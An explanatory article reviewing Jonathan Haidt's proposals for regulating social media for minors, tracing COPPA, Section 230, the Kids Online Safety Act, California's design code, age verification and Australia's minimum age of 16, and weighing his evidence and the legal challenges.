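# Jonathan Haidt's policy proposals for regulating AI and tech products used by minors

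## The laws of the 1990s and Haidt's first proposals, 2021 to 2022

Jonathan Haidt, who wrote *The Anxious Generation* (2024), is a social psychologist at New York University's business school. He holds that social media is a major cause of the rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm among adolescents, especially girls, that began in the United States, Britain and Canada in the early 2010s. Since 2021 he has campaigned for laws that would raise the minimum age for social media accounts, require checks on users' ages, and make companies legally responsible for designs that harm children. Since 2025 he has wanted lawmakers to treat AI chatbots with the same suspicion. His proposals started as a complaint about two American laws passed in the 1990s, before Facebook existed.

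### COPPA and Section 230

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA, requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. It does not regulate what children may see. Because getting consent is laborious, most sites and apps state that users must be at least 13, and many parents came to mistake that number for a safety rating. Haidt calls 13 the "age of internet adulthood", the age at which a child may accept a company's terms and give away data without a parent's consent.

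The age limit of 13 has a more complicated history than Haidt usually gives. Edward Markey, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the House bill, first set the limit at 16. In *Why Australia is Setting a Minimum Age of 16*, his introduction to a guest essay in his newsletter After Babel, Haidt attributes the change to lobbying by e-commerce companies and says it had nothing to do with maturity or safety. The companies did lobby, but Jargon (2019) reported in *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood* that civil liberties groups also opposed 16, because teenagers who needed a parent's permission might lose access to information about birth control and abortion, or to help with abuse. A former Federal Trade Commission official also told her that regulators had used "under 12" as a rule of thumb for advertising since the 1970s. Research on when children can recognise an advertisement supported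 that rule, the official said, so there was a developmental reason for a lower limit, though a narrow one.

The U.S. Senate's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998* (1998), as introduced that July, defined a child as anyone under 16. But according to ProPublica's summary, the bill required parental consent only for children under 13 and gave older children weaker protections for their data, so a 15-year-old could still have signed up without a parent's consent. Markey told Jargon about the final cutoff of 13, "It was too young and I knew it was too young then."

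Haidt also objects to how COPPA is enforced. A company whose service isn't aimed at children is liable only if it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. It lacks that knowledge if it never asks users their age or if they lie. The Benton Institute's *Where 20 years of child online protection law went wrong* describes popular services that avoid asking for this reason. The age threshold was still 13 in mid-2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *COPPA 2.0 redline Senate vs. House* (2026), a markup of the statute with pending amendments, showed a proposal to raise it to 14.

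Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that others post. If a man libels his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the man but not Facebook, whereas a newspaper that printed the same libel as a reader's letter could be liable. Most courts have interpreted this protection to cover ranking and recommending posts too, and Haidt objects to that part.

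Section 230's protection has limits. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has said the law can provide a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued. In 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for addictive design features that contributed to harming a young woman's mental health, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA*. Her claim was about the product rather than any particular post. Companies have therefore been held liable under the existing statute in some of the ways Haidt wanted.

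### The evidence to the UK Parliament

On 21 October 2021 Haidt gave evidence to the committee examining Britain's draft Online Safety Bill. He called the bill's duty of care "great", according to the transcript, the UK Parliament's *Consideration of governments draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. But he objected that the bill treated harm as a matter of children taking in bad content, which a good enough filter could remove.

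Haidt told the committee that content moderation was "a dead end". Drawing on the whistleblower Frances Haugen, he said that Facebook caught about 5% of hate speech and less than 1% of violence and intimidation. His more fundamental reason was that much of the harm he described comes from pictures that no moderator would take down, such as one of a girl's best friend celebrating with other friends.

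Haidt wanted children kept off the platforms until 16, or at least until 13 with the limit properly enforced. He argued that families are in a collective action trap, in which each lets its child join because the other children have joined, though none of them wants this. A default that applies to everyone might free them, whereas warnings and lessons cannot, because each family would still have to leave alone. For the same reason, he thought it would be enough for a company to keep out 95% of underage users, since a platform with only a few classmates on it has little appeal. He said companies that did no better than at present should be open to lawsuits, like a tobacco company that put cigarette machines everywhere and did nothing when children lied about their age. Shortly before a call with Mark Zuckerberg, he had made a fake account for his daughter to confirm that nothing would stop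 him.

He also proposed ending liability protection for any platform that uses an algorithm to choose what people see, and called this "the most important thing we can do". He did not have the same concern about feeds in reverse chronological order.

This last proposal fits badly with his own account of the harm. Taking away Section 230 would only expose a company to claims that the law already recognises, such as libel. Nobody can sue over a photograph of a birthday party, and the photograph would appear in a chronological feed too. Most of the protection for the girls he was describing would therefore have to come from the age limit. The liability change bears more directly on the spread of conspiracy theories and political anger, and Haidt told the committee that it would have "huge benefits for all the democracy concerns".

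Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who had led the work on Britain's design code for children, put to Haidt the objection that companies become cautious when they fear a regulator, and lawful speech suffers. His fellow witness Jim Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media and a teacher of constitutional law, accepted that there was a balance to strike. Haidt disagreed, saying "There is no problem with balance" unless regulators insist on deciding which posts may stay up. His own measures concerned who may hold an account and how far a post travels. He had learned that one Facebook user invited 300,000 people to groups devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory. A cap on invitations, set at a level that 99% of users never reach, would stop that without anyone judging the content.

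He seems to be right about the cap on invitations. An age limit is a harder case because it restricts speech, even though it favours no viewpoint. It takes a place to speak and read away from everyone under 16, and adults may have to prove their age to keep theirs.

The argument fails when applied to liability for algorithms. Haidt wanted to stop companies "amplifying the most toxic stuff", and when the chairman pressed him on content that is harmful but legal, he suggested holding companies liable for effects such as violence. Somebody must then decide which posts are toxic or which of them led to the violence, and a company unsure of the answer will demote anything contentious. The chilling effect that Kidron asked about would then come from ranking rather than removal. Haidt's comparison of platforms with newspapers does not help his case, because American newspapers are liable for what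 they print but also have a constitutional right to choose it.

American courts have not settled how far that right extends to feeds. Masnick (2026), a Techdirt writer and critic of this kind of regulation, reads the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) as making clear that the First Amendment protects content moderation. But Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge refused to block a California law against showing children algorithmic feeds without parental consent, reasoning that algorithms predicting what a user will find interesting are not protected speech. Haidt's distinction between speech and reach may hold for such feeds, but it looks weaker where a company ranks posts by its own standards.

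### The requests to Congress and the design code

Haidt's proposals for the United States were milder. In *The Dangerous Experiment on Teen Girls*, a November 2021 essay in the *Atlantic*, he argued that legislators should act on the preponderance of the evidence, the standard in civil trials, rather than wait for proof beyond reasonable doubt. He wanted Congress to give researchers access to platform data and to raise the COPPA age. He thought parents and schools could meanwhile agree, without legislation, on a norm of delaying social media until high school.

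On 4 May 2022 Haidt testified at a Senate hearing on platform transparency. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Platform Transparency* (2022) lists him with four other witnesses. He again asked for data access and a higher COPPA age, this time with enforcement. He also asked Congress to copy the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, which took the place of the school norm among his proposals. The three requests did not include Section 230, which he had put first in London.

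The design code was Kidron's project, and she and Haidt argued for a Californian version that same month in *California has an opportunity to shape how the world protects children online* (Kidron and Haidt, 2022). They write that the British code treats everyone under 18 as a child and applies to any service that children are likely to use, whether or not the company made it for them. Companies must work out in advance how a product might affect children and reduce the risks. In response to the code, YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s, TikTok stopped sending teenagers late-evening notifications, and Instagram and TikTok blocked direct messages to children from adults they did not know.

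Kidron and Haidt saw two virtues in this design. The code can cover products that nobody has invented yet because it sets principles instead of detailed rules, and it avoids censorship by not setting narrow rules about content. American judges soon considered both claims.

California's legislature passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act unanimously in 2022. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the act took effect, and in September 2023 a district court blocked all of it. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit lifted most of that order but continued to block the central duty, which would have required companies to assess and mitigate the risk that children will come across harmful material. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* welcomed the ruling, arguing that this duty deputised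 private companies to censor. Kidron and Haidt had praised the British code for holding companies responsible for algorithms that recommend self-harm or suicide material, and it is hard to see how a company could meet that responsibility without judging content.

The district court blocked the entire act again in 2025. On 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit narrowed that order too, in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), because NetChoice had challenged the act on its face without showing what it does across its full range of applications. But the judges continued to block the act's limits on companies' use of children's data and its ban on "dark patterns", which are interface designs that steer users into choices against their interest. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), they found phrases such as "materially detrimental", "well-being" and "best interests of children" too vague.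 A company would have to guess what is best for millions of children at once, without knowing each child's circumstances as a family court can, and would face penalties of up to $7,500 per child for an intentional violation.

The remaining parts of the California law took effect on 3 April 2026, according to Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026). Companies must set children's privacy settings high by default, restrict the collection of children's precise location, and either estimate users' ages or give all users the protections required for children. They must also enforce their own published terms, which, as written, could apply to a platform that announces a minimum age of 13 and ignores it. The rulings are preliminary, and the case continues. So far, judges have blocked the open-ended principles that Kidron and Haidt most admired, and the surviving parts are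 mostly specific privacy rules.

### The dispute over correlations

The case for any of these laws rests on the claim that social media harms minors' mental health. Haidt starts with timing, writing in the *Atlantic* essay that hospital admissions for self-harm among American girls aged 10 to 14 doubled between 2010 and 2014, while admissions among women in their early twenties did not rise. Over the same years, the share of high-school students using social media daily rose from about 63% to 80%. Timing alone cannot rule out other causes, so he gave the Senate two further kinds of evidence. Studies of individuals found correlations between social media use and poor mental health of about 0.10 to 0.15 for all adolescents and 0.15 to 0.22 for girls. Of the experiments he had collected, ten found an effect and four did not.

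A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 one quantity does not help predict the other. Its square gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with the other, which is 1% at 0.10 and just under 5% at 0.22. Correlations this small can still accompany a sizeable difference in risk. If use and distress both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.20, a girl one and a half standard deviations above average in use has about a 16% chance of being among the most distressed tenth, compared with about 6.5% for a girl one standard deviation below average. This is how Haidt could also say that heavy users among girls are two or three times as likely as light users to report depression. Neither the correlation nor the difference in risk shows whether the distress or the use came first.

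In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then at Oxford, analysed data on 355,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain and found that the link between digital technology use and lower well-being was no larger than the link with eating potatoes. Haidt told the UK Parliament committee that the correlation in their main study was 0.04. He and the psychologist Jean Twenge replied with co-authors in 2020 and 2022. Haidt says in *Social Media*, a page of summaries of his own work, that the first reply identified six analytical decisions that had lowered the correlation. In the second, they re-ran the analysis on the same large datasets, but looked at social media instead of all screens and at girls instead of all adolescents, and removed the psychological control variables. The correlation rose to about 0.20.

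Haidt and Twenge have the stronger case on the first two changes, because researchers cannot test a claim about girls on Instagram by averaging in boys watching films. The control variables are harder to judge. If social media worsens the psychological traits that the controls measure, then controlling for them hides part of its effect. But if girls who already have those traits are drawn to social media, then leaving the controls out means attributing earlier problems to social media. Researchers cannot determine which is happening from survey data collected at a single moment.

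Experiments can, in principle, show whether social media causes harm. But a count of ten experiments against four is weak evidence of the size of an effect, and almost none of them studied young teenagers, the group whose access the laws would restrict. Haidt also has a reason to expect both correlational studies and experiments to understate the harm. He argues that social media changed the social life of whole schools, so a girl who stays off it is cut off from her friends and may be no happier than the girls who use it. If he is right, comparing heavy users with light ones misses much of the damage, and so does asking one student to quit for a month while her friends carry on. A small correlation would then no longer be strong evidence against him, which makes his theory harder to test with the data he was citing. Better evidence would come from places that social media reached at different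 times. Andrew Leigh, the Australian minister who wrote the guest essay that Haidt introduced, cites one such case, in which students' mental well-being declined as Facebook spread from one American university to the next. Those students were also older than the children Haidt wants to keep off social media.

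## The campaign for a duty of care and the Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 to 2026

In chapter 10 of *The Anxious Generation*, published in March 2024, Haidt calls on governments to impose a duty of care on companies whose products children use, raise the age of internet adulthood to 16, help make age verification workable, and encourage schools to go phone-free. Congress already had a duty of care bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced in 2022. In December 2024, Haidt urged the House to pass it.

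### What KOSA would require

The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (KOSA) would cover online platforms, video games, messaging apps and streaming services that minors use or are reasonably likely to use. *The Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2024), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, lists the exemptions, which include email, private messaging, schools, libraries and nonprofits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the bill, says KOSA would apply to Ravelry, a commercial site for knitters, but not to Archive of Our Own, a nonprofit library of fan fiction.

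Companies would have to take "reasonable care" whenever they create or run a design feature, so as to prevent or reduce certain harms to minors. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which briefs members of Congress, sorted the harms in that year's version into six groups:

- mental health disorders, including anxiety, depression, eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour
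- patterns of use that resemble addiction
- violence, bullying and harassment
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the marketing of drugs, tobacco, gambling or alcohol
- predatory or deceptive marketing and other financial harms

The 2025 version of the bill is narrower on depression and anxiety, which count only if they have clinically diagnosable symptoms and are related to "compulsive usage". The bill defines compulsive usage as repetitive behaviour that is set off by something external and is reasonably likely to cause psychological distress.

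Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. To hold a company liable, the regulator would have to show that the company had failed to do what a sensible company in its position would have done. Showing that a child who used its app fell ill would not be enough.

A separate part of the bill sets more specific requirements. Companies must give minors the most protective privacy settings by default and provide ways to limit features that keep them on the service longer, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. A company can tell in advance whether it has met these requirements, but not whether it has met the duty of care.

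The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duty. The bill originally let state attorneys general enforce it too, but the sponsors removed that power in 2024 after critics warned that some would use it against material on abortion or gay and transgender life. EFF thinks the change achieves little, because attorneys general could still enforce the bill's rules on default settings and could choose their targets by what a site publishes. The bill gives families no right to sue.

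Two clauses limit the duty. Under the first, companies need not stop a minor from "deliberately and independently searching for, or specifically requesting, content". The second bars the government from enforcing the duty on the basis of viewpoints that the First Amendment protects. The sponsors added this second clause in late 2024 after talks with Elon Musk's company X, and EDUCAUSE's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* describes it as the key revision in the 2025 version.

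### The essay of December 2024

In July 2024 the Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3, in a package with an update to COPPA. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, then held it back, citing free speech. With about a week of the session left, Haidt and his lead researcher, Zach Rausch, published an essay in After Babel, reposted as ParentMap's *Congress Must Pass the Kids Online Safety Act by Christmas*. (The repost carries an update date of June 2026, but its argument belongs to that week.)

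They ask the reader to imagine a free toy that kills dozens or hundreds of children a year and harms millions more. Parents cannot keep it away from their children without watching them constantly, even at school. Congress writes a modest bill that would remove a few of the toy's most dangerous features and leave children free to play with it. The bill passes the Senate by a landslide, but House leaders kill it without a believable reason.

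Haidt and Rausch defend the comparison with the companies' own documents, many of which came out through lawsuits. By November 2022, Snap's staff were discussing 10,000 user reports a month of sextortion, in which a blackmailer obtains intimate pictures and threatens to publish them. Snap's researchers found that at least 700,000 users a day were exposed to drug content in the areas they scanned. A TikTok executive said that the product had compulsive use "baked into it". At Instagram, about 20% of users aged 13 to 15 told the company that someone had bullied them in the past seven days, and 13% had received unwanted sexual advances.

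Some of the figures in Haidt and Rausch's essay are weaker than they look. They write that 6% of teenage girls in the United States and 13% in Britain traced a desire to harm or kill themselves to Instagram. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported those numbers in 2021, gave them as shares of the teenagers who had reported suicidal thoughts, a much smaller group. The essay also refers to "hundreds of parents" whose children died by suicide within days of being sextorted, but the only count it gives is the FBI's figure of 20 suicides linked to 12,600 cases between October 2021 and March 2023. One in eight Instagram users say that the app made thoughts of suicide or self-injury worse. They may be right about the cause, but their judgement is hard to check.

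The essay's main argument does not depend on these figures. Haidt and Rausch concede that researchers still disagree about whether social media caused the population-wide rise in anxiety and depression. But they argue that harm to particular children "cannot be denied" either way, and that parents whose children died after sextortion have not mistaken correlation for causation.

This is a good argument for the bill's provisions on exploitation and drugs, but a much weaker one for those on mental health, the main subject of Haidt's book. When a blackmailer drives a boy to suicide within days, or a teenager dies of a pill bought through Snapchat, the cause is clear. Nobody has to explain the national depression rate before asking the company to make it harder for strangers to reach children. The cause is harder to establish for depression and eating disorders. To know whether Instagram made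 a particular girl ill, one has to know whether she would have fallen ill anyway, and researchers were trying to answer that question with the population studies that the essay sets aside.

Haidt and Rausch's account of the bill also differs from its text. They say that it protects children "younger than 16", but KOSA covers everyone under 17, as Digital Policy Alert's *Kids Online Safety Act 2025 (SB 1748) was introduced* records. They may have had Haidt's own proposed age limit in mind. They also say that companies would have to remove design features known to contribute to suicide, eating disorders, substance abuse and sexual exploitation. The bill would require companies to take reasonable care, which might mean changing a feature, switching it off for some users or adding a warning. Their summary also omits anxiety and depression, which the bill covers.

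They suggest that Johnson's real motive may have been money. They note that Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had spent more than $200,000 a day to block the bill, and that Meta had announced a $10 billion AI facility in his home state of Louisiana. They offer no evidence that either fact influenced him, and civil liberties groups were opposing KOSA on the same grounds he gave.

### A search and a recommendation

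Haidt and Rausch answer the free speech objection by arguing that KOSA regulates design choices, not content, and so has "no implications for free speech". Two hypothetical cases help show how far that is true. In the first, a 15-year-old girl searches a video app for an extreme diet by name. In the second, a girl of the same age has watched a few fitness videos, and the app's feed begins to show her posts that praise starvation.

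The clause protects the first girl's search, so the company need not block it and whoever made the videos may leave them up. What she sees afterwards is less clearly covered. EFF gives the example of a minor who finds a forum about drug and alcohol use through a search and keeps reading. The clause covers the search, but perhaps not everything she then reads there, and the forum's operator would struggle to prove how she arrived. If the video app uses the first girl's search to fill her feed with similar posts, she is soon in the same position as the second girl.

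The duty applies in full to the second girl's case, because a recommendation system is a design feature and eating disorders are a listed harm. The company could give all minors a feed in date order from accounts they have chosen, or stop the feed after an hour, without knowing what any video was about. But most companies would want to keep their recommendations, and they could instead stop recommending posts about extreme dieting. They would then need software to find those posts, and it would also catch some posts by people describing their recovery.

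If a feed with endless scrolling and autoplay showed a teenager only knitting videos, she might lose sleep, but nobody would say the app had promoted an eating disorder. Masnick, the Techdirt critic of such laws, makes this point against regulating design at all, arguing that features like endless scrolling do their supposed harm only through the content people see. EFF compares the duty of care to a law that punished booksellers for putting certain books in the front window. Such a law would nominally regulate how shops are arranged, but would in effect regulate the books.

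Masnick's objection goes too far as a general rule. Autoplay at two in the morning keeps a child awake whatever is playing, and a setting that lets strangers message her is dangerous even before anyone sends a message. KOSA can therefore address compulsive use and sexual exploitation by regulating design without regulating content, but it mostly can't do the same for eating disorders and suicide unless companies give up personalised feeds for minors. Some of Haidt and Rausch's own evidence also concerns content. They cite TikTok figures on the shares of various kinds of abusive material that its moderators failed to remove, including half of the content glorifying the sexual assault of minors.

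The search clause answers the censorship objection less fully than its supporters suppose. EFF's *Get Real, Congress* (2023) argues that leaving minors free to search while limiting what platforms may show them is still censorship. How serious that is depends on how companies would respond. A later EFF analysis predicts that sites, mainly small services, will remove lawful posts or shut minors out, while the largest platforms would offer teenagers a different version. Meta already leaves up users' accounts of their own struggles with eating disorders but does not recommend them. Teenagers who look for these posts can still find them, but some who would have been helped by coming across them may never see them.

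The clause on viewpoint also makes the duty harder to enforce. A post that praises starvation and a post by someone who has recovered from anorexia take opposite views of the same subject. If the Federal Trade Commission may not enforce the duty on the basis of viewpoint, it's hard to see how it could penalise a company for recommending the first but not for recommending the second. It might instead rely on evidence about the feed's effects, such as evidence that the company knew its system was sending more and more dieting videos to girls who were already losing weight. That case would be about design, but it would be much harder to bring than Haidt and Rausch's essay suggests.

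### The Senate and House bills, 2025 to 2026

KOSA lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced it on 14 May 2025 with the support of both parties' Senate leaders.

House Republicans wrote an alternative, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, which combined 12 bills. The House passed it by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Instead of a duty of care, the act requires platforms to have "reasonable policies" to address harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs and alcohol. Its version of KOSA also covers fewer services than the Senate bill, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026) and its web comparison of the two bills. It applies only to platforms whose main purpose is sharing users' own content, which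 have accounts that others can search for and follow, and which use personal data for advertising or recommendations. The Senate bill would cover a streaming service that shows only films, but the House version would not.

The two sides also fought over state law. Before June, the House bill would have overridden stricter state rules. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, negotiated a change that allows states to go further, and he told the House that states could pass their own duty of care. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, still objected that the bill would help companies defend themselves in court against claims that their products had harmed children. Pallone's change may not resolve her objection, because a company could still cite its federally approved "reasonable policies" as evidence that it had been careful enough.

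In June 2026 the White House was offering to back KOSA and federal age verification if Congress would block state laws on AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*.

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved an amended KOSA. NetChoice, the trade association that had sued over California's design code, objected to "federal bureaucrats" having a say in what children read (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026). Shortly before the midterm elections, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did. Roll Call reported in October that members of each chamber regarded the duty of care as a red line (*Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026). Neither bill sets a minimum age of 16 for accounts.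 Both will lapse in early January 2027 unless the two chambers agree on a text first.

### The verdicts and the Meta settlement

While Congress debated, plaintiffs won in court under older laws. New Mexico took Meta to trial over the safety of children on its platforms and won in 2026. The California verdict against Meta and YouTube over addictive design came the same year.

On 26 August 2026, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with nearly all the other states. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years, according to Ortutay, Chan and Huamani in *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States*. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives a lower figure and counts one state fewer. Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms were too soft. Meta will turn off features such as "like" counts for young users, and ABC7 New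 York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. The settlement needed court approval, and Meta still faced suits by individuals and school districts.

Haidt told the UK Parliament committee in 2021 that companies should be open to lawsuits if they kept failing to exclude underage children. In the December 2024 essay, he and Rausch valued the litigation mainly for the information it revealed. They based much of their case for KOSA on state attorneys general's filings against Snap and TikTok, and called it fortunate that Kentucky had redacted its TikTok brief so badly that readers could copy the text behind the black bars.

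The settlement shows that lawsuits can also change the product. A daily limit and hidden "like" counts serve nearly the same purpose as KOSA's default settings, and they apply whatever a child is watching. Meta accepted them by contract, so the states did not have to test whether a legislature could impose the same limits under the First Amendment.

But the terms bind only Meta, so a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Meta evidently saw this problem, since it will pay the full sum only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims*. Companies seem to be in a version of the collective action trap that Haidt describes among families, in which none wants to be the first to hold back. A statute would bind them all at once and apply before a child is harmed,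 whereas a negligence claim like the one in California requires an injury and proof of what caused it.

Companies can also use arbitration agreements to keep some victims out of court. At a Senate hearing on 17 November 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said that the gaming platform Roblox's terms bound families whose children had been sexually exploited there to take their claims to private arbitration. The day before, he and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, had introduced a bill to stop such agreements from applying when a minor is harmed online. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that another of their bills was in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill. That bill would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that had intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated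 the abuse. Its liability is much narrower than KOSA's duty of care, but unlike KOSA, it would give victims a right to sue.

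## A minimum age of 16 and how ages would be checked, 2024 to 2026

KOSA would not change the minimum age for opening a social media account, which Haidt has separately pressed to raise. Australia became the first country to set the minimum at 16 when its law took effect on 10 December 2025. Soon afterwards, in After Babel's *Why Every Country Should Set 16 (or Higher) as the Minimum Age*, he argued that other countries should follow with laws that set the age at 16 or above, allow no exception for parental consent, restrict accounts but not content, and define social media by its design features.

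### Why 16

Haidt bases the age of 16 on puberty, when, in his account, the brain is unusually malleable and is shaped by whatever a child does repeatedly. Puberty generally begins between 8 and 13 in girls and a year or two later in boys. Doctors divide it into five Tanner stages, and the median girl reaches the last one between 15 and 16, while the median boy reaches it at 16 or 17. A limit of 15, which France was considering, would therefore admit most children before puberty ends.

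These figures make a stronger case against a minimum age of 15 than for one of 16. By Haidt's own figures, at least half of boys are still in puberty on their 16th birthday. He says that 18 would be better still, and that he chose 16 in *The Anxious Generation* because it was the highest age he thought many jurisdictions would enact. In their World Happiness Report chapter, *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) put the end of puberty a little earlier, at 15 or 16 for most adolescents, which weakens the contrast between limits of 15 and 16.

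He also cites a 2022 paper by Orben and colleagues, who found that heavy use most strongly predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15. Taken alone, this finding would support a limit of 16 for boys and 14 for girls. Orben's team also found a sensitive period at around 19 in both sexes, which Haidt's essay leaves out. None of these limits would cover that period.

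### Parental consent and the collective action trap

The rule against parental consent goes further than Haidt's 2022 request to the Senate to raise COPPA's age to 16, which would still have let a 14-year-old join with a parent's permission. Haidt now thinks such permission defeats the purpose, because children can then say, often correctly, that all their friends' parents have agreed.

The best evidence for this trap comes from a 2023 study of American college students led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, which Haidt and Rausch summarise in their chapter. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked how much they would want if most other students on campus gave up the app too, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would have paid to get off the app along with their peers.

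The second answer suggests that a student who wants $59 to leave TikTok is mostly afraid of being left out, rather than satisfied with the app. This is why Haidt doesn't accept an app's popularity as proof that its users, or their parents, want it. But these students were adults, and they were putting a price on a month in which most of their peers really did leave. A law can put 14-year-olds in the same situation only if it gets most of them off the platforms.

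Ravi Iyer, a former Facebook data scientist who collaborates with Haidt, has argued for letting parents decide. He wrote several paragraphs of the chapter on governments and technology companies in *The Anxious Generation*. In *How Apple, Google, and Microsoft Can Help Parents Protect Children*, Iyer (2024) points out that children mature at different rates, and that some, including some gay and transgender teenagers, may benefit from earlier access. A uniform age gives those families no way to act on what they know about their child. Haidt would have to argue that those families lose less than everyone else gains, which the Bursztyn study doesn't measure.

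### Accounts and design features

Restricting accounts rather than content lets lawmakers avoid arguing over which posts are harmful, a persistent dispute in the debate over KOSA. Haidt compares opening an account to signing a contract. Without an account, a child can still watch a video that a teacher assigns, but strangers can't message her, the app can't send her notifications at night, and the company has much less data for choosing what she sees next.

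Children can still see a good deal of harmful material under an account limit. Haidt told UnHerd's Freddie Sayers (2026) that an Australian child can still search YouTube for ways to kill himself. In an internal Instagram survey that Haidt quotes, 19% of users aged 13 to 15 had seen unwanted sexually explicit posts in the past week. An account limit does less to prevent this than to prevent the sexual advances and bullying that the survey also recorded. The comparison with a contract also leaves out that a child without an account can't post or reply.

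Haidt wants the law to define social media by features because people would dispute which companies belong on any list. A definition by features could cover a video game that lets adults approach children, and a company could avoid it by removing the feature, as he wants. His essay gives examples of such features but no list. Haidt and Rausch's chapter comes closer to a definition. It names user profiles, content made by users, networking, interactivity and, in most cases, a feed chosen by an algorithm, though the first four would also describe most hobby forums.

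### Ways of checking

Most services have asked only for a date of birth, which a child can invent. A government ID is much harder to fake, but a company that collects one learns an adult's name and exact age, and the stored documents attract hackers. A child can also borrow a parent's ID, or sign up through a VPN, software that makes a device appear to be in a country with no age rule. Haidt doesn't want ID to be the only option, and he says the Australian law requires platforms to offer an alternative.

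Most platforms in Australia use face scans instead. A company such as Yoti estimates the user's age from a picture and tells the platform whether the user is old enough. Adults have to show their face but don't have to give their name. Haidt concedes that the method "doesn't work that well", and it is bound to be least reliable for the 15-year-olds whom the law is meant to exclude. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found in its March 2026 compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age*, that some platforms let children repeat the same check until they passed. If a 15-year-old had an independent 20% chance of passing each time, she would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

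Haidt prefers to have the device handle the age check. *The Anxious Generation* proposes that Apple, Google and Microsoft create a setting called "age check" that would be on by default when a parent sets up an account for a child under 18. Websites would detect the setting and could refuse the child an account or turn off a feature such as messages from strangers. Adults would not have to do or show anything. A child could get round the check by using a device without the setting, such as an older brother's laptop. Haidt accepts this and compares it to alcohol, where having to find an older brother to buy it reduces drinking but does not end it.

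This proposal is hard to reconcile with his rule on parental consent. The book lets parents turn age check off, so a 13-year-old could still beg them to do it. A legislature could remove that choice, but the device would then enforce the state's decision, whereas Iyer's main argument for the setting was that it gives parents control.

The version Haidt described to Sayers in July 2026 also differs from the book's. The operating system would tell a platform only whether a new user was over 16. In the book's version, a device that sends no signal is assumed to belong to an adult. In the newer one, every adult who opens an account needs a device that can confirm they are over 16, so Apple or Google must know their age and have some evidence for it. The platform learns very little, which is an improvement on ID checks. But when Haidt claims that the method carries "zero privacy risk," he ignores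 what the operating system's maker has to know.

### Privacy and free speech

Sayers asked Haidt about the libertarian fear of a "papers, please" internet, in which people must prove who they are before they can read or speak. Haidt called the danger real but said that Australia had done nothing like it, because the check happens once, when someone opens an account. That isn't quite right even for Australia, whose law also covers existing accounts. Platforms have to work out which of their current users are under 16, which means judging the ages of adults too.

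Haidt's own examples include age checks on access to content, with no account or contract involved. He told Sayers that a device setting would stop a boy from visiting Pornhub, and that Pornhub could "send down a ping" to an adult's device and let the adult in. There may be good reasons for such a check, but he can't defend it by saying that age checks apply only to accounts.

Haidt said that countries following Australia could "go in harder and harder". Sayers then asked whether governments would start gently and tighten the rules every year. Haidt replied that he meant holding companies to a rising standard, not placing tighter restrictions on people or speech. But a company meets a stricter standard by testing its users more strictly. Better technology may make each test less intrusive, as Haidt expects, but a platform that wants its face scans to miss fewer 15-year-olds will also have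 to challenge more 18-year-olds.

Haidt responded to the argument that parents should decide by saying that even married couples with PhDs who understand the technology usually fail to control what their children do online, and that a single parent making dinner has even less chance. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks parental controls already work, but a weaker one to Iyer's proposal for controls simple enough to work.

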